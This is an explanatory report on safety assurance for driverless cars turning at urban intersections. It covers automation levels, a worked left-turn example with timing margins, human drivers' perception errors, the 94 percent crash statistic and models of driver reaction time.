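# Safety assurance for automated vehicles in mixed traffic at urban intersections

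## Urban intersections and the road users who share them

Safety assurance for automated vehicles means showing, by argument and evidence, that a vehicle with no human driver is safe enough for the roads it uses. The vehicle's automated driving system, the hardware and software that watch the road, steer and brake, does all of the driving. These vehicles already operate in mixed traffic, sharing city streets with people who drive, cycle and walk. Intersections are the hardest place to share because road users from several directions need the same few square metres of asphalt within seconds of each other, and they work out the order using rules, lights, glances and a fair amount of guessing.

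### Who goes first, and where paths meet

Priority, or right of way, is the legal right to go first, and the rules for it vary by intersection. Traffic lights give each direction its turn. Where there are stop or yield signs, traffic on the major road has priority and drivers on the minor road wait for a gap. A stop sign also requires them to stop when the road looks empty. At the all-way stops common in North America, every driver must stop, and the first to arrive goes first. Some intersections, mostly in quiet residential streets, have no traffic control, so only the general traffic code applies. In most countries that drive on the right, a driver there yields to traffic from the right. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) write in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that intersections without signals "require full negotiation via behavioral norms only". This overstates the legal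 position, but drivers do sometimes settle who goes first by waving each other through.

A conflict point is a place where the paths of two road users cross. In the simplest conflict, two vehicles drive straight on from streets at right angles and meet in the middle, usually because one driver ran a red light or stop sign, or misjudged the traffic on the major road. When a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, both directions may have a green light, so the turning driver must wait for a gap. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn when no signal phase, such as a green arrow, holds back the oncoming traffic. A driver who turns out of a side street into a lane in front of another vehicle creates a merging conflict, and the vehicle behind has to brake if the first one accelerates slowly. Rear-end conflicts occur at the stop line when one driver brakes for a yellow light and the driver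 behind expected to continue through. A vehicle turning right crosses the crosswalk and perhaps a cycle lane, where people going straight often have a green light at the same time and may approach from behind the driver's shoulder.

Signals are good at preventing conflicts between vehicles on crossing streets, provided everyone obeys them, but they do much less for turns. When both directions have a plain green light, vehicles turning left have to cross oncoming traffic on every cycle, and turning vehicles also cross the paths of pedestrians. Signals also make drivers stop more often, which leads to rear-end collisions.

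Shinde and his co-authors, engineers at the automated trucking company Torc Robotics, list 21 things an automated vehicle must be able to do on motorways, in cities and in freight yards, and they rank the unprotected left turn as the most safety-critical. The ranking is based on engineering judgement rather than crash counts, but it is understandable, because the vehicle has to judge the oncoming traffic, watch the crosswalks for people and hold a stable curve at the same time.

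### Driving without a human fallback

Most regulators and companies use the scale from SAE International, an engineering society, which numbers driving automation from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the technology helps with steering, speed or both while a person drives. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for level 2 systems, keeps that person responsible throughout. At level 3, the system does all of the driving in certain conditions, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 do not require this. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a level 4 system as one that performs the whole driving task and also the fallback, which is the response when a part fails or conditions exceed what the system can handle. A level 5 system does the same without any built-in limit on conditions.

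That limit is the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other circumstances for which the manufacturer designed the system. The domain can be very small. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met SAE International's definition of level 4 for decades, so the level alone gives little idea of how hard the driving is. No test determines the level. The manufacturer assigns it to describe what it set out to build, and SAE International does not treat it as a judgement of safety. Even a level 5 car is only expected to drive where a typically skilled human could, so it too would pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood.

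No level 5 vehicle is in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes level 5 as still in development and level 4 as limited to deployments such as taxi services in certain cities, including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* explains that the system does the driving at both levels, but a level 4 system can drive only within set limits. Waymo keeps extending its driverless taxi service to more cities and weather conditions, but its cars remain level 4 as long as such limits apply. In May 2026 it suspended or restricted some operations after its cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio.

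A level 4 car that cannot continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In SAE International's example, a car that suffers a failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. But the definition also permits a stop within the car's current travel path. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection sits on one or more conflict points, blocks other road users' view, and may have cross traffic with a green light coming at it a few seconds later. A human driver would usually creep clear, but a level 4 car can do only what its software still allows. If the driving system itself has failed, a simpler function stops the car on its path, even if that is inside the intersection.

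Companies keep people on call to help their automated vehicles. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person only gives information or advice and the car keeps driving itself. An assistant might, for example, tell the car that an object in the lane is an empty bag and that it can drive on. Remote assistance requires a working connection and an available person. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, the software asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests piled up, leaving some cars waiting. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in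 the middle of the intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also hit cellular networks. Waymo did not say how many crossings went badly, so the failure rate is unknown. The company has since given its cars more information about outages so that they cross more decisively.

A passenger could not have helped, because passengers have no role in the driving. Tesla's Cybercab, which CBT News reported was carrying the public in parts of Austin, has no steering wheel.

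### One left turn, in metres and seconds

One example is a driverless car turning left from a city street with one lane each way, right-hand traffic and a 50 km/h limit. The car and the oncoming lane both have a green light, and there is no left-turn arrow.

The driverless car is 5 m long and stands in the middle of the intersection. The conflict point is the 2 m wide strip of road that an oncoming car will drive through, and it begins 9 m from the driverless car's nose, measured along the curve of the turn. The crosswalk over the side street, where pedestrians also have a green light, begins 3 m beyond the conflict point. A human-driven car is approaching from the opposite direction at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and is 83 m from the conflict point when the driverless car starts to move. The driverless car accelerates at 2 m/s² for three seconds and then holds 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) through the rest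 of the turn.

| Seconds after start | Driverless car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts from rest | 83 m away, 6.0 s |
| 3.0 | Nose enters the conflict point | 42 m away, 3.0 s |
| 3.8 | Nose reaches the crosswalk | 30 m away, 2.2 s |
| 4.2 | Tail leaves the conflict point | 25 m away, 1.8 s |
| 6.0 | Well into the side street | Reaches the conflict point |

The oncoming driver has priority, so the driverless car must wait unless it can get across without forcing that driver to react. The gap is the time the turning car has before the next vehicle with priority arrives, here 6.0 s. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before two road users meet, or before one of them reaches the conflict point, if neither changes speed or course. The measure depends heavily on that assumption. Time to collision equals the gap at the start, then falls to 3.0 s when the driverless car's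 nose enters the oncoming vehicle's path and 1.8 s when its tail leaves. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the next one reaching it, here 1.8 s, and can be known only after both have passed.

A gap that sounds generous therefore leaves less than two seconds to spare, and the 4.2 s crossing time excludes sensing and deciding.

The numbers are round, but they are close to what people do. In *Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left*, Junghans, Krauns and colleagues (2021) filmed this manoeuvre at a signalised intersection in Braunschweig, Germany, with two oncoming lanes instead of one. They compared 27 turns by a level 3 test car, with a safety driver on board, and 70 by human drivers. When they first accelerated, the human drivers were 8.4 m from the conflict point and took 2.8 s to reach it, while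 the test car was 9.8 m away and took 3.9 s (all medians). Its engineers had limited its acceleration so that the safety driver could react to a fault, which made the car slower through the most exposed part of the turn. If a car that slow kept a constant speed once it reached the conflict point, it would need about 5.3 s to get clear, leaving 0.7 s of the 6 s gap.

Human drivers in the comparison had a median post-encroachment time of 1.73 s, while the test car's median was 6.35 s. But the test car never turned in front of an oncoming vehicle. It rejected gaps of up to about 8 s, partly because its sensors could not see far enough, so its 6.35 s is the time it let pass after the traffic had gone by. The human figure is also low for the site, where the median over all 1,235 filmed left turns was 3.33 s, although values between 1.5 and 2.0 s were the most common and values under one second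 were rare. Junghans and colleagues also cite earlier work in which drivers left 2.26 s when comfortable and 1.50 s when hurried. By that scale, the turn in the example, at 1.8 s, is ordinary for a human driver, if slightly impatient.

### Claims, assumptions and evidence

Safety assurance is the attempt to establish, in a form other people can check, whether it is safe for the car to go at 6 s. It starts from a claim, for instance that within its operational design domain the car can turn left across oncoming traffic without unreasonable risk. The claim rests on assumptions, each of which needs evidence. Engineers write this up as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and regulators have begun to ask for one.

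For the left turn the assumptions would include at least these:

- the sensors can pick out a car 83 m away, in any light and weather in which the company lets the vehicle run;
- the road gives enough grip for the planned acceleration;
- the oncoming driver will more or less hold speed for the next six seconds;
- nobody will step onto the crosswalk at the wrong moment.

Track tests can answer many questions about the sensors, and the operational design domain can exclude icy conditions. However, Shinde and colleagues stress that the domain specifies only where and when the car may drive, not what it must be able to do there. The Congressional Research Service found that companies, universities and research institutes had reached no consensus on a method for assessing the safety of automated vehicles.

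The assumptions about other people are the difficult ones because the vehicle controls only itself. If the oncoming driver sees a light that has been green for a while and accelerates gently, at 1 m/s², the car arrives after 5.1 s instead of 6.0 s, travelling at 68 km/h, and the margin falls from 1.8 s to 0.9 s. If the driver had already been doing 70 km/h and the software had assumed the car was travelling at the speed limit, the margin would be 0.1 s. Radar should catch the second error because it measures speed directly, but it cannot measure what a driver is about to do.

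The risk is greater if a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk. The driverless car should stop short of the crosswalk, but its rear 2 m will then still block the oncoming car's path. By then the oncoming car is less than 30 m away, and the two will collide unless the oncoming driver has already begun to brake.

Waiting for a bigger gap helps with all of this, but only up to a point, because a car in the middle of the intersection has to leave before the cross traffic gets a green light. Until then it is stopped in a moving lane, and the driver coming up behind may be watching the same oncoming traffic and expecting the car to go.

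## Perception errors and overload in human drivers

The people around the driverless car, including the driver behind it and an oncoming driver who may also turn left, have to notice it, judge its speed and predict what it will do next. They usually get this right. Researchers have studied their mistakes for decades, but mostly in encounters between human-driven vehicles, and the most detailed national count of them is nearly twenty years old.

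Between 2005 and 2007, investigators for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) surveyed crashes at the scene and recorded a "critical reason" for each, meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the collision unavoidable. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed the crashes that began with a vehicle turning or crossing at an intersection. There were an estimated 787,000 of these nationwide, or 36% of the crashes the survey covered. In 96% of them, the investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver.

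| Critical reason assigned to a driver | At intersections | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| False assumption about another's action | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Turned with an obstructed view | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Illegal manoeuvre | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Distraction inside the vehicle | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| Misjudged gap or another's speed | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Inattention, such as daydreaming | 3.4% | 3.7% |
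| Distraction outside the vehicle | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Too fast or aggressive | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| Sleep, illness or passing out | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| Poor control of the vehicle | 0.8% | 15.9% |
| Other or unknown | 13.7% | 15.9% |

Away from intersections, drivers mostly went too fast or handled the car badly. At intersections they mostly failed to notice somebody.

The fieldwork behind these figures ended before most drivers owned a smartphone, so the distraction shares may well be too low for today. The survey also covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which a light passenger vehicle needed a tow. *Crash Factor Analysis in Intersection-Related Crashes* (2021) uses newer records of crashes and near-crashes from a US programme that fitted cameras and sensors to volunteers' cars. These recordings can show where a driver was looking, which a roadside investigator has to work out afterwards.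 But the volunteers are not a national sample, so the recordings cannot simply be used to update Choi's percentages.

### Failing to see

"Inadequate surveillance" covers drivers who never looked and drivers who looked and noticed nothing. It takes an eye tracker to tell them apart.

Researchers in Toronto tracked the eye movements of 19 drivers aged 35 to 54 as each made two right turns off a main road downtown. Eleven drivers failed to make a necessary check, and in every case the missed check was for cyclists, according to the University of Toronto's *More than half of drivers don't look for cyclists and pedestrians* (2018). The study was small and covered only one city, and a missed check seldom ends in a crash. However, the drivers wore a device that recorded where they looked, which should have made them more careful than usual.

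Other drivers look but still pull out, an error researchers call "looked but failed to see". According to *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*, most such crashes with motorcycles in Britain happen at urban T-junctions without signals, and the drivers typically report that they had checked carefully.

Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, reproduced the problem in a simulator built around a real car. Drivers came to a crossroads where one vehicle was approaching from each side at 30 mph (48 km/h). In the last of three experiments, the researchers first estimated the distance at which each of 45 drivers would pull out half of the time. This distance averaged about 82 m, or six seconds, almost exactly the gap in the example turn. They then had vehicles approach from that distance, blanked the screen as soon as the driver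 began to pull out, and asked what had been coming.

In three experiments by Robbins and colleagues, drivers failed to mention an approaching motorcycle on 13 to 18% of occasions but seldom left out a car. Eye-tracking glasses in the last experiment showed that, of the 16 drivers who left out a motorcycle, five had never looked at it and 11 had looked straight at it. Those 11 had looked for about as long as they did on the occasions when they remembered. But when they forgot, they had turned their heads more often since their last look at the motorcycle (1.55 times on average, against 0.64), and more time had passed (2.2 seconds, against 1.0). The researchers suggest that these drivers saw the motorcycle and then lost it from short-term memory while they checked other directions.

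That reading is sensible, but it rests on 11 people, and the researchers did not control how much each person searched. Someone who cannot name a motorcycle when facing a blank screen might still have braked for it on a real road. Even so, the result matters for a driverless car, because a driver's face turned towards it is weak evidence that the driver has noticed it. Software that treated a look as proof of awareness would have been wrong about all 11 drivers. A driverless taxi does at least have the advantage of being larger than the cyclist next to it.

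### Judging speed and arrival time

A driver who has seen an approaching vehicle still has to estimate when it will arrive, and the vehicle's size distorts that estimate. *Motorcycle accident risk could be inflated by a time to arrival illusion* (2005) reports experiments in which two groups of student drivers (28 and 33 people) watched videos of oncoming vehicles that cut out before the vehicle arrived, then pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. Across approach speeds, they expected motorcycles to arrive later than cars or vans. One possible explanation was that a motorcycle is too small for people to see it growing as it approaches, but in the second experiment the motorcycle still seemed to arrive later in clips where the growth was visible for both kinds of vehicle. Caird and Hancock (1994), in *The Perception of Arrival Time of On-coming Vehicles at an Intersection*,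 had already found that vehicle type affected such judgements in a simulated left turn.

It is less clear whether the illusion changes what drivers do. Robbins and colleagues found nearly the same threshold for cars (82.4 m) and motorcycles (81.7 m), but in another simulator experiment by Robbins, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of motorcycles. The motorcycle's position in its lane may also matter. In *Motorcyclist's lane position as a factor in right-of-way violation collisions*, Sager, Yanko and colleagues (2014) had 17 students in a simulator wait to turn left across traffic moving at 50 km/h and press a button whenever they would have gone. The test gaps lasted three, four or five seconds, and the turn took about three. The students accepted 70% of the gaps in front of a motorcycle on the left of its lane, 60% in front of a car and 55% in front of a motorcycle on the right of its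 lane. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. A motorcycle on the left comes almost straight down the turning driver's line of sight, so it barely moves against the background, and the driver has to judge its approach mainly from its growing size.

Drivers also seem to judge gaps by distance when they should judge them by time. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, had 17 people turn left in a simulator across the path of a single oncoming car, which came into view when a truck in front of them drove off. The car was 70 or 90 m away and would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. Drivers were more willing to turn when the car was farther away, even when the arrival time was the same, although the farther car was then going faster. At 5.5 seconds, the nearer car was travelling at 46 km/h and the farther one at 59 km/h. An automated vehicle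 that keeps to the speed limit at least does not expose drivers waiting to cross its path to this error.

People also judge speed imprecisely. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, observers at the side of a simulated road could tell two approach speeds apart only when they differed by about 18 km/h, and two arrival times only when they differed by about 0.74 seconds. The observers had a pedestrian's viewpoint, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for drivers. By these thresholds, a driver would barely notice the difference between 50 and 70 km/h, which cut the margin in the example turn from 1.8 s to 0.1 s.

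### Expecting the other driver to give way

Some drivers collide even though they saw each other clearly. For example, when the light turns yellow, a driver waiting to turn left may assume that the oncoming car will stop, while the oncoming driver assumes that the turning car will wait.

Choi found that false assumptions about other people were the critical reason for about 42,300 left-turn crashes at traffic lights, compared with the 20,700 expected if the critical reason were unrelated to the manoeuvre or the type of traffic control. They accounted for a fifth of the left-turn crashes at signals for which investigators named a specific driver error, and inadequate surveillance accounted for about half. Drivers aged 24 and under also made false assumptions at signals more often than expected, in about 18,000 crashes compared with 10,700.

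The category covers any wrong guess about what somebody would do, including expecting them to yield. Assigning it also depends on an investigator working out, after a collision, what a driver had been thinking, and drivers have reasons to describe their thinking favorably. Choi warns that the critical reason is subjective. But coding habits alone are unlikely to double the number in one type of turn.

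### Blocked views

A car's windshield pillars, mirrors and hood hide parts of the road from the driver. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, mapped these blind zones for 168 vehicle designs and matched them to police reports of pedestrian crashes in seven US states. They measured the hidden share of a quarter circle reaching 18 m from the car's front left corner. When more than 30% of this area was hidden, the odds that a pedestrian crash involved a left turn rather than straight-ahead driving were about 70% higher than when 20% or less was hidden. This compares types of crash, so it does not mean that each left turn was 70% more dangerous. Nearly all the vehicles were older designs without automatic braking for pedestrians.

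Hu and Cicchino found no effect for right turns. They suggest that drivers turning right are often busy watching traffic from their left and never look right, which fits what the Toronto researchers saw.

In *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections*, Jagtap and Jermakian (2025) used the blind zones of 20 vehicles to simulate how long a walking pedestrian stays hidden from a driver turning at 15 to 25 km/h. In left turns, a pedestrian coming from the driver's side was hidden for 1.7 seconds on average, and one from the passenger's side for 0.8 seconds. In the study's example turn, a human driver would reach the crosswalk after 3.8 seconds, so 1.7 seconds is a large part of the time available to notice a pedestrian.

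Other traffic also blocks drivers' views. Most of the drivers in Choi's "obstructed view" category had another moving vehicle between them and the approaching traffic, and almost all of them were turning left. Pillars do not block an automated vehicle's sensors when the sensors are mounted outside the cabin, but trucks still do. Human drivers may also fail to see the automated vehicle because a pillar in their own car hides it.

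### Overload

A driver can also have too much to watch. A person making the example turn must judge the oncoming car and any vehicle behind it, watch the signal, check both ends of the crosswalk, look for a cyclist coming up beside the oncoming traffic, and steer. The oncoming car travels 14 m during each second the driver spends looking at the crosswalk. In *Preparing to Resume a Permissive Left-Turn Task*, a dissertation about drivers taking back control from an automated system, Qin (2021) notes that the turn becomes complex when oncoming traffic is heavy and usable gaps are tight or few.

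Workload is roughly the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they often use NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, time pressure, effort and other factors. They can also ask drivers to press a button when a light or buzzer goes off every few seconds. Slow or missing responses suggest that the driving left little attention to spare. Pupil size and heart rate also change with workload, but lighting and stress affect them too. All these methods work better for an hour on a motorway than for a left turn, where the hard part lasts a few seconds. The questionnaire ratings combine those seconds with the rest of the drive, and the button task adds to the load that researchers want to measure.

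Overload differs from distraction, in which the driver attends to something unrelated to driving, such as a phone, and from impairment, in which alcohol, drugs, fatigue or illness has reduced the driver's abilities. A sober, rested driver with the phone switched off can still be overloaded. The investigators had categories for distraction and for falling asleep or passing out, but none for overload, so a driver who missed a pedestrian because too much was going on would count under inadequate surveillance. The survey also measures impairment poorly, because it left out the night hours, when drunk driving is most common. A company running a driverless fleet can identify the intersections that overload drivers in general, even though it cannot know which nearby drivers are drunk or texting.

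Load most clearly affects scanning. Researchers at Oregon State University had drivers turn left without a green arrow in a simulator. Streetsblog USA (2013) reported that drivers watching the oncoming lane for a chance to go were less vigilant about pedestrians, and that 5 to 11% of drivers did not look for people in the crosswalk at all. The forgotten motorcycles fit this pattern, since forgetting was associated with more searching.

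The effect of load on gap choice is much less certain. An overloaded driver might give up and wait, or might go after an incomplete check. None of the gap experiments above varied the load. Sager and colleagues came close by accident, because a simulated car behind the participants honked whenever they let three test gaps in a row go by. That is a realistic kind of pressure, but every participant was subject to it, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

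### The 94 percent argument

Supporters of automated vehicles often argue that automation will remove about 94% of crashes, because human error causes that share and computers do not make human errors. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary of the same 2005–07 survey. Investigators examined a sample of 5,470 crashes, which represented about 2.19 million, and assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of them (±2.2 points).

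NHTSA's summary assigns the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes. The critical reason is usually the last failure in a chain of events, and investigators normally assigned only one per crash, so this figure is not the share of crashes that drivers caused. NHTSA states that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault, but people still read it that way. A Maine resident who wrote to the state legislature about vehicle inspections attached the summary as evidence that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure 2%. The investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail and recorded mostly what they could see from outside.

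The effect of the coding is clearest for blocked views. The survey attributed about 58,000 crashes at intersections alone to drivers who turned with an obstructed view, but only about 6,000 crashes at all locations to view obstructions in the environment. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of 2.19 million crashes, as one should expect from a method based on the last thing to go wrong. Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, a road safety group, told Streetsblog USA (2020) that the 94% "myth" draws attention away from dangerous roads and high speed limits. Her criticism is fair, but the figure has some value, because in nearly all of these crashes a driver did something, or failed to do something, just before the collision, and a better driver could have prevented many of them.

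An automated vehicle should be better than a human driver in some respects. It does not text or fall asleep, and it can watch every direction at once. But it can still make false assumptions and have its view obstructed, and these two problems account for about 16% of driver errors at intersections. The software in the example turn also assumes that the oncoming driver will hold a steady speed. An automated vehicle can make mistakes outside the categories of human error too, such as waiting in the middle of an intersection for a remote assistant to answer.

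The argument fails most clearly in crashes where another driver makes the error. About 4.03 million vehicles were involved in those 2.19 million crashes, so a typical crash had a second vehicle, often with a driver to whom the investigators assigned no critical reason. Suppose that automated vehicles do 10% of all driving, never make an error, and otherwise meet the same traffic as everyone else. They would replace the erring driver about one time in ten and so prevent about 9% of crashes. They could prevent more by avoiding the consequences of other drivers' errors, but only within physical limits. A car doing 50 km/h that brakes hard on dry asphalt, at 8 m/s², needs 12 m to stop even if it reacts instantly. If a driver who has not noticed it turns into its lane 10 m ahead, it will still be doing about 20 km/h when it reaches that vehicle, unless it has room to swerve.

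### Meeting a car with no driver

There are reasons to suspect that people make more of these errors around automated vehicles, but very little direct evidence. Robbins, Sager, Bontje and their colleagues all studied encounters with conventional traffic, and Qin's dissertation concerns drivers who take over from automation inside their own car.

Driverless cars could distract human drivers because they are unfamiliar. A driver who stares at an empty driver's seat is not checking the crosswalk, and the Nottingham results suggest that the driver may also forget what they saw a moment earlier. If so, the effect should weaken as people get used to the cars, and it should be smaller in Phoenix than in a city where the service has just started. A different problem may then arise if drivers learn that the cars always give way and start pushing in front of them.

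Unfamiliar braking and hesitation seem to be the more serious concern. The test car in Braunschweig rejected gaps of up to about 8 seconds and took longer than human drivers to reach the conflict point. A driver behind it who would have accepted a 6-second gap may be watching the oncoming lane, see such a gap, and start moving, assuming the car in front has already left. Drivers make this mistake behind human-driven cars too, but the automated vehicle creates more opportunities for it.

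The lack of eye contact with a driver probably matters less in the example turn than people think, because an oncoming driver 83 m away cannot read anybody's face. At an all-way stop, or with a pedestrian a few metres away, a look or a wave can settle who goes first, and a car without a driver removes that signal. The signal is unreliable, though, since many of the drivers who missed a motorcycle had looked directly at it.

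Researchers cannot tell from crash counts alone whether drivers crashed because an automated vehicle surprised them or because they were following too closely, which people also do behind human drivers. To find out, they would have to show drivers the same braking and hesitation from a car with a person at the wheel and from a car without one, and compare how the drivers respond.

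## Assumed reaction times

Designers of driverless cars cannot know whether an oncoming driver is alert, tired or reading a message, so they have to assume how quickly that driver will respond. Reaction time is the time from when a driver could first recognise a hazard to when they start to respond, usually by braking.

### From seeing to slowing

The driver first notices something and recognises it as a car, then works out that it will be in the way and chooses between braking and steering. To brake, the driver moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake pedal and presses it, and the brakes then take a moment to build up force. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for US traffic engineers, uses similar stages (detection, identification, decision and response), but its reaction time ends when the driver begins to brake or steer.

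Green's *Driver Reaction Time* gives 0.2 to 0.3 s for the foot movement and about 0.3 s for the brake build-up in an emergency, but notes that recent data suggest a longer build-up. Most studies stop measuring when the foot touches the pedal, so the build-up must be added to their reaction times. Anyone using a published figure should check where the measurement ended.

Green estimates that a surprised driver takes 1.2 s to notice and decide, then 0.3 s to move a foot to the brake. At 50 km/h, the car travels 21 m in that time, another 4 m while the brakes build up, and 12 m under hard braking on dry asphalt. It covers two thirds of its stopping distance before the brakes are working fully, although this fraction is slightly too high because the car already slows during the build-up.

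### Expectation, age and distraction

Laboratory reaction times are short partly because the volunteers know what is coming. The experimenter tells them which signal to expect and how to respond, such as by pressing a pedal when a light comes on, and the light comes on at a definite instant. A driver on the road has no instructions and usually has good reason to expect nothing to happen. Drivers also tend to hesitate when another driver breaks a rule, because they expect the offender to stop.

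Green estimates longer reaction times when drivers are less prepared to brake. A driver who is ready to brake takes 0.7 s, and one responding to an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, takes 1.25 s. A surprise from the side, such as a car crossing close in front, roughly doubles the first figure to 1.5 s. For a surprise straight ahead, his estimate is a few tenths of a second shorter.

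Reaction times measured on real roads vary more than these values suggest. *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 s for most published results. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* finds a mean of about 1.1 s to an unexpected object across four braking studies. Drivers in actual emergencies were slower. According to Visual Expert, Green's website, Wood and Zhang (2021) found means of 2.03 s in crashes and 1.60 s in near-crashes, with standard deviations of about 1.5 s for both. Given this spread and the long tail typical of reaction times, probably more than a third of those drivers took longer than 1.5 s.

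Wood and Zhang also found the fastest reactions in the most severe crashes, probably because people brake sooner when the hazard is already close. A short reaction time may therefore reflect the urgency of the situation more than the driver's skill.

Reaction times also depend on when measurement starts. According to Visual Expert, Olson and Sivak's widely used 1986 experiment had drivers return to the scene and point out where they had first seen the obstacle, when they already knew what to look for. Measuring from the moment a driver notices a hazard leaves out any delay in noticing it, and failure to notice is the most common failure at intersections. For an automated vehicle deciding whether to turn, it is more useful to measure from the moment the other driver could first have seen the vehicle.

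According to Green, healthy older people are hardly slower in simple, reflex-like responses but can be much slower when the task is complex or visibility is poor. Some braking studies find no age difference, perhaps because older drivers have more experience and drive more slowly. Approaching a busy intersection at dusk is closer to the complex case. Phones and in-car displays add between 0.3 s and a second or more to reaction time.

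Green now warns readers against relying on the reaction times in his original review, which has more than 1,300 citations. He regrets the impression the review left, because he thinks no standard reaction time can exist.

### A clock with no clear start

Laboratory studies time reactions from the onset of a stimulus, but hazards in traffic often have no clear onset. If a car on a side road approaches at a steady speed and fails to yield, the driver on the main road has had it in view for several seconds, and there is no single moment when it became a hazard. Brake lights are also a poor starting point for timing when two cars are approaching a red light, because the driver behind expects them.

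In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström, Liu and two colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, explain response timing by what the driver expects. In their account, a driver approaches expecting, for instance, that the car waiting to turn left will keep waiting. Observations that fit the expectation change nothing. Those that don't fit are surprising, and the surprise accumulates until it passes a threshold and the driver brakes or swerves. People would brake unnecessarily if the threshold were too low and too late if it were too high. Surprise accumulates faster when evidence arrives quickly, so drivers respond faster to sudden hazards than to slowly developing ones.

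Surprise has to be measured before it can be added up. One common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer had given to what then happened. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applies this measure to traffic. If an oncoming driver thinks there is a 95% chance that a waiting car will stay put, the surprise is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, if the car stays and −ln 0.05, or 3.0, if it goes. In practice, a model trained on recorded traffic predicts a probability distribution for each vehicle's position a second or so later, and the software compares this prediction with the vehicle's actual position.

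Engström and colleagues feed this signal s(t) into an equation for the activation A, which represents how strongly the driver now believes in the conflict:

dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + noise

The constant k sets how quickly surprise adds to the accumulated evidence A, and λ makes older evidence decay. The driver responds when A reaches 1. The paper demonstrates this version on a single simulated cut-in.

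Most of its results come from a simpler version that people can apply by hand to video. An annotator marks the first surprising evidence and then the moment when the evidence is complete. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. The researchers fitted a straight line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes recorded in volunteers' cars in the US:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

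The response time runs from the first surprising evidence until the car starts to slow, so it includes the foot movement and any lag in the brakes.

For crossing paths, the first surprising moment can be when the other car would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stop short of the driver's lane. The evidence is complete when that car enters the lane. In the example turn, the driverless car starts from rest 9 m from the conflict point and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the near edge of the conflict point is treated as the lane's edge, the car reaches the 3 m/s² limit after 2.3 s, when it is moving at 4.6 m/s with 3.6 m left, and enters the lane at 3.0 s. The ramp-up time is therefore 0.7 s. The predicted response time is just under 1 s, so the oncoming driver begins to slow about 3.3 s after the driverless car first moved. The driver then has 38 m left and needs 32 m to stop at 3 m/s².

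The same response took 3.3 s when timed from the car's first movement, 1 s from the first surprise, and 0.3 s from the car's entry into the lane. Much of the hesitation that Green includes in reaction time occurs before timing starts here.

The calculation also treats the turn as an emergency, and the model applies only to emergencies. An oncoming driver who correctly judges that the driverless car will clear the lane with 1.8 s to spare may not respond at all. Suppose a pedestrian then steps out, and the driverless car, which has been moving at a steady 6 m/s since 3.0 s into the turn, brakes at 6 m/s². It stops one second later, short of the crosswalk but with its rear still in the lane. For the oncoming driver, the surprise begins when the car starts to slow, at 3.3 s, and is complete when it stops, at 4.3 s. The paper has no rule for a car that stops halfway across, but the same reasoning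 gives a response time of 1.1 s. The driver would begin braking 4.4 s into the turn, with about 22 m left, and would need 4.4 m/s² to stop in time. This driver is as attentive as the one in the original calculation, but has to brake half as hard again after reasonably expecting the car to clear the lane.

There is good evidence that the situation determines how quickly drivers respond. Engström and colleagues cite an analysis in which the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the differences in average response time across published experiments with a braking car ahead. Markkula and colleagues (2016) reached a similar view from real rear-end emergencies in *A farewell to brake reaction times*.

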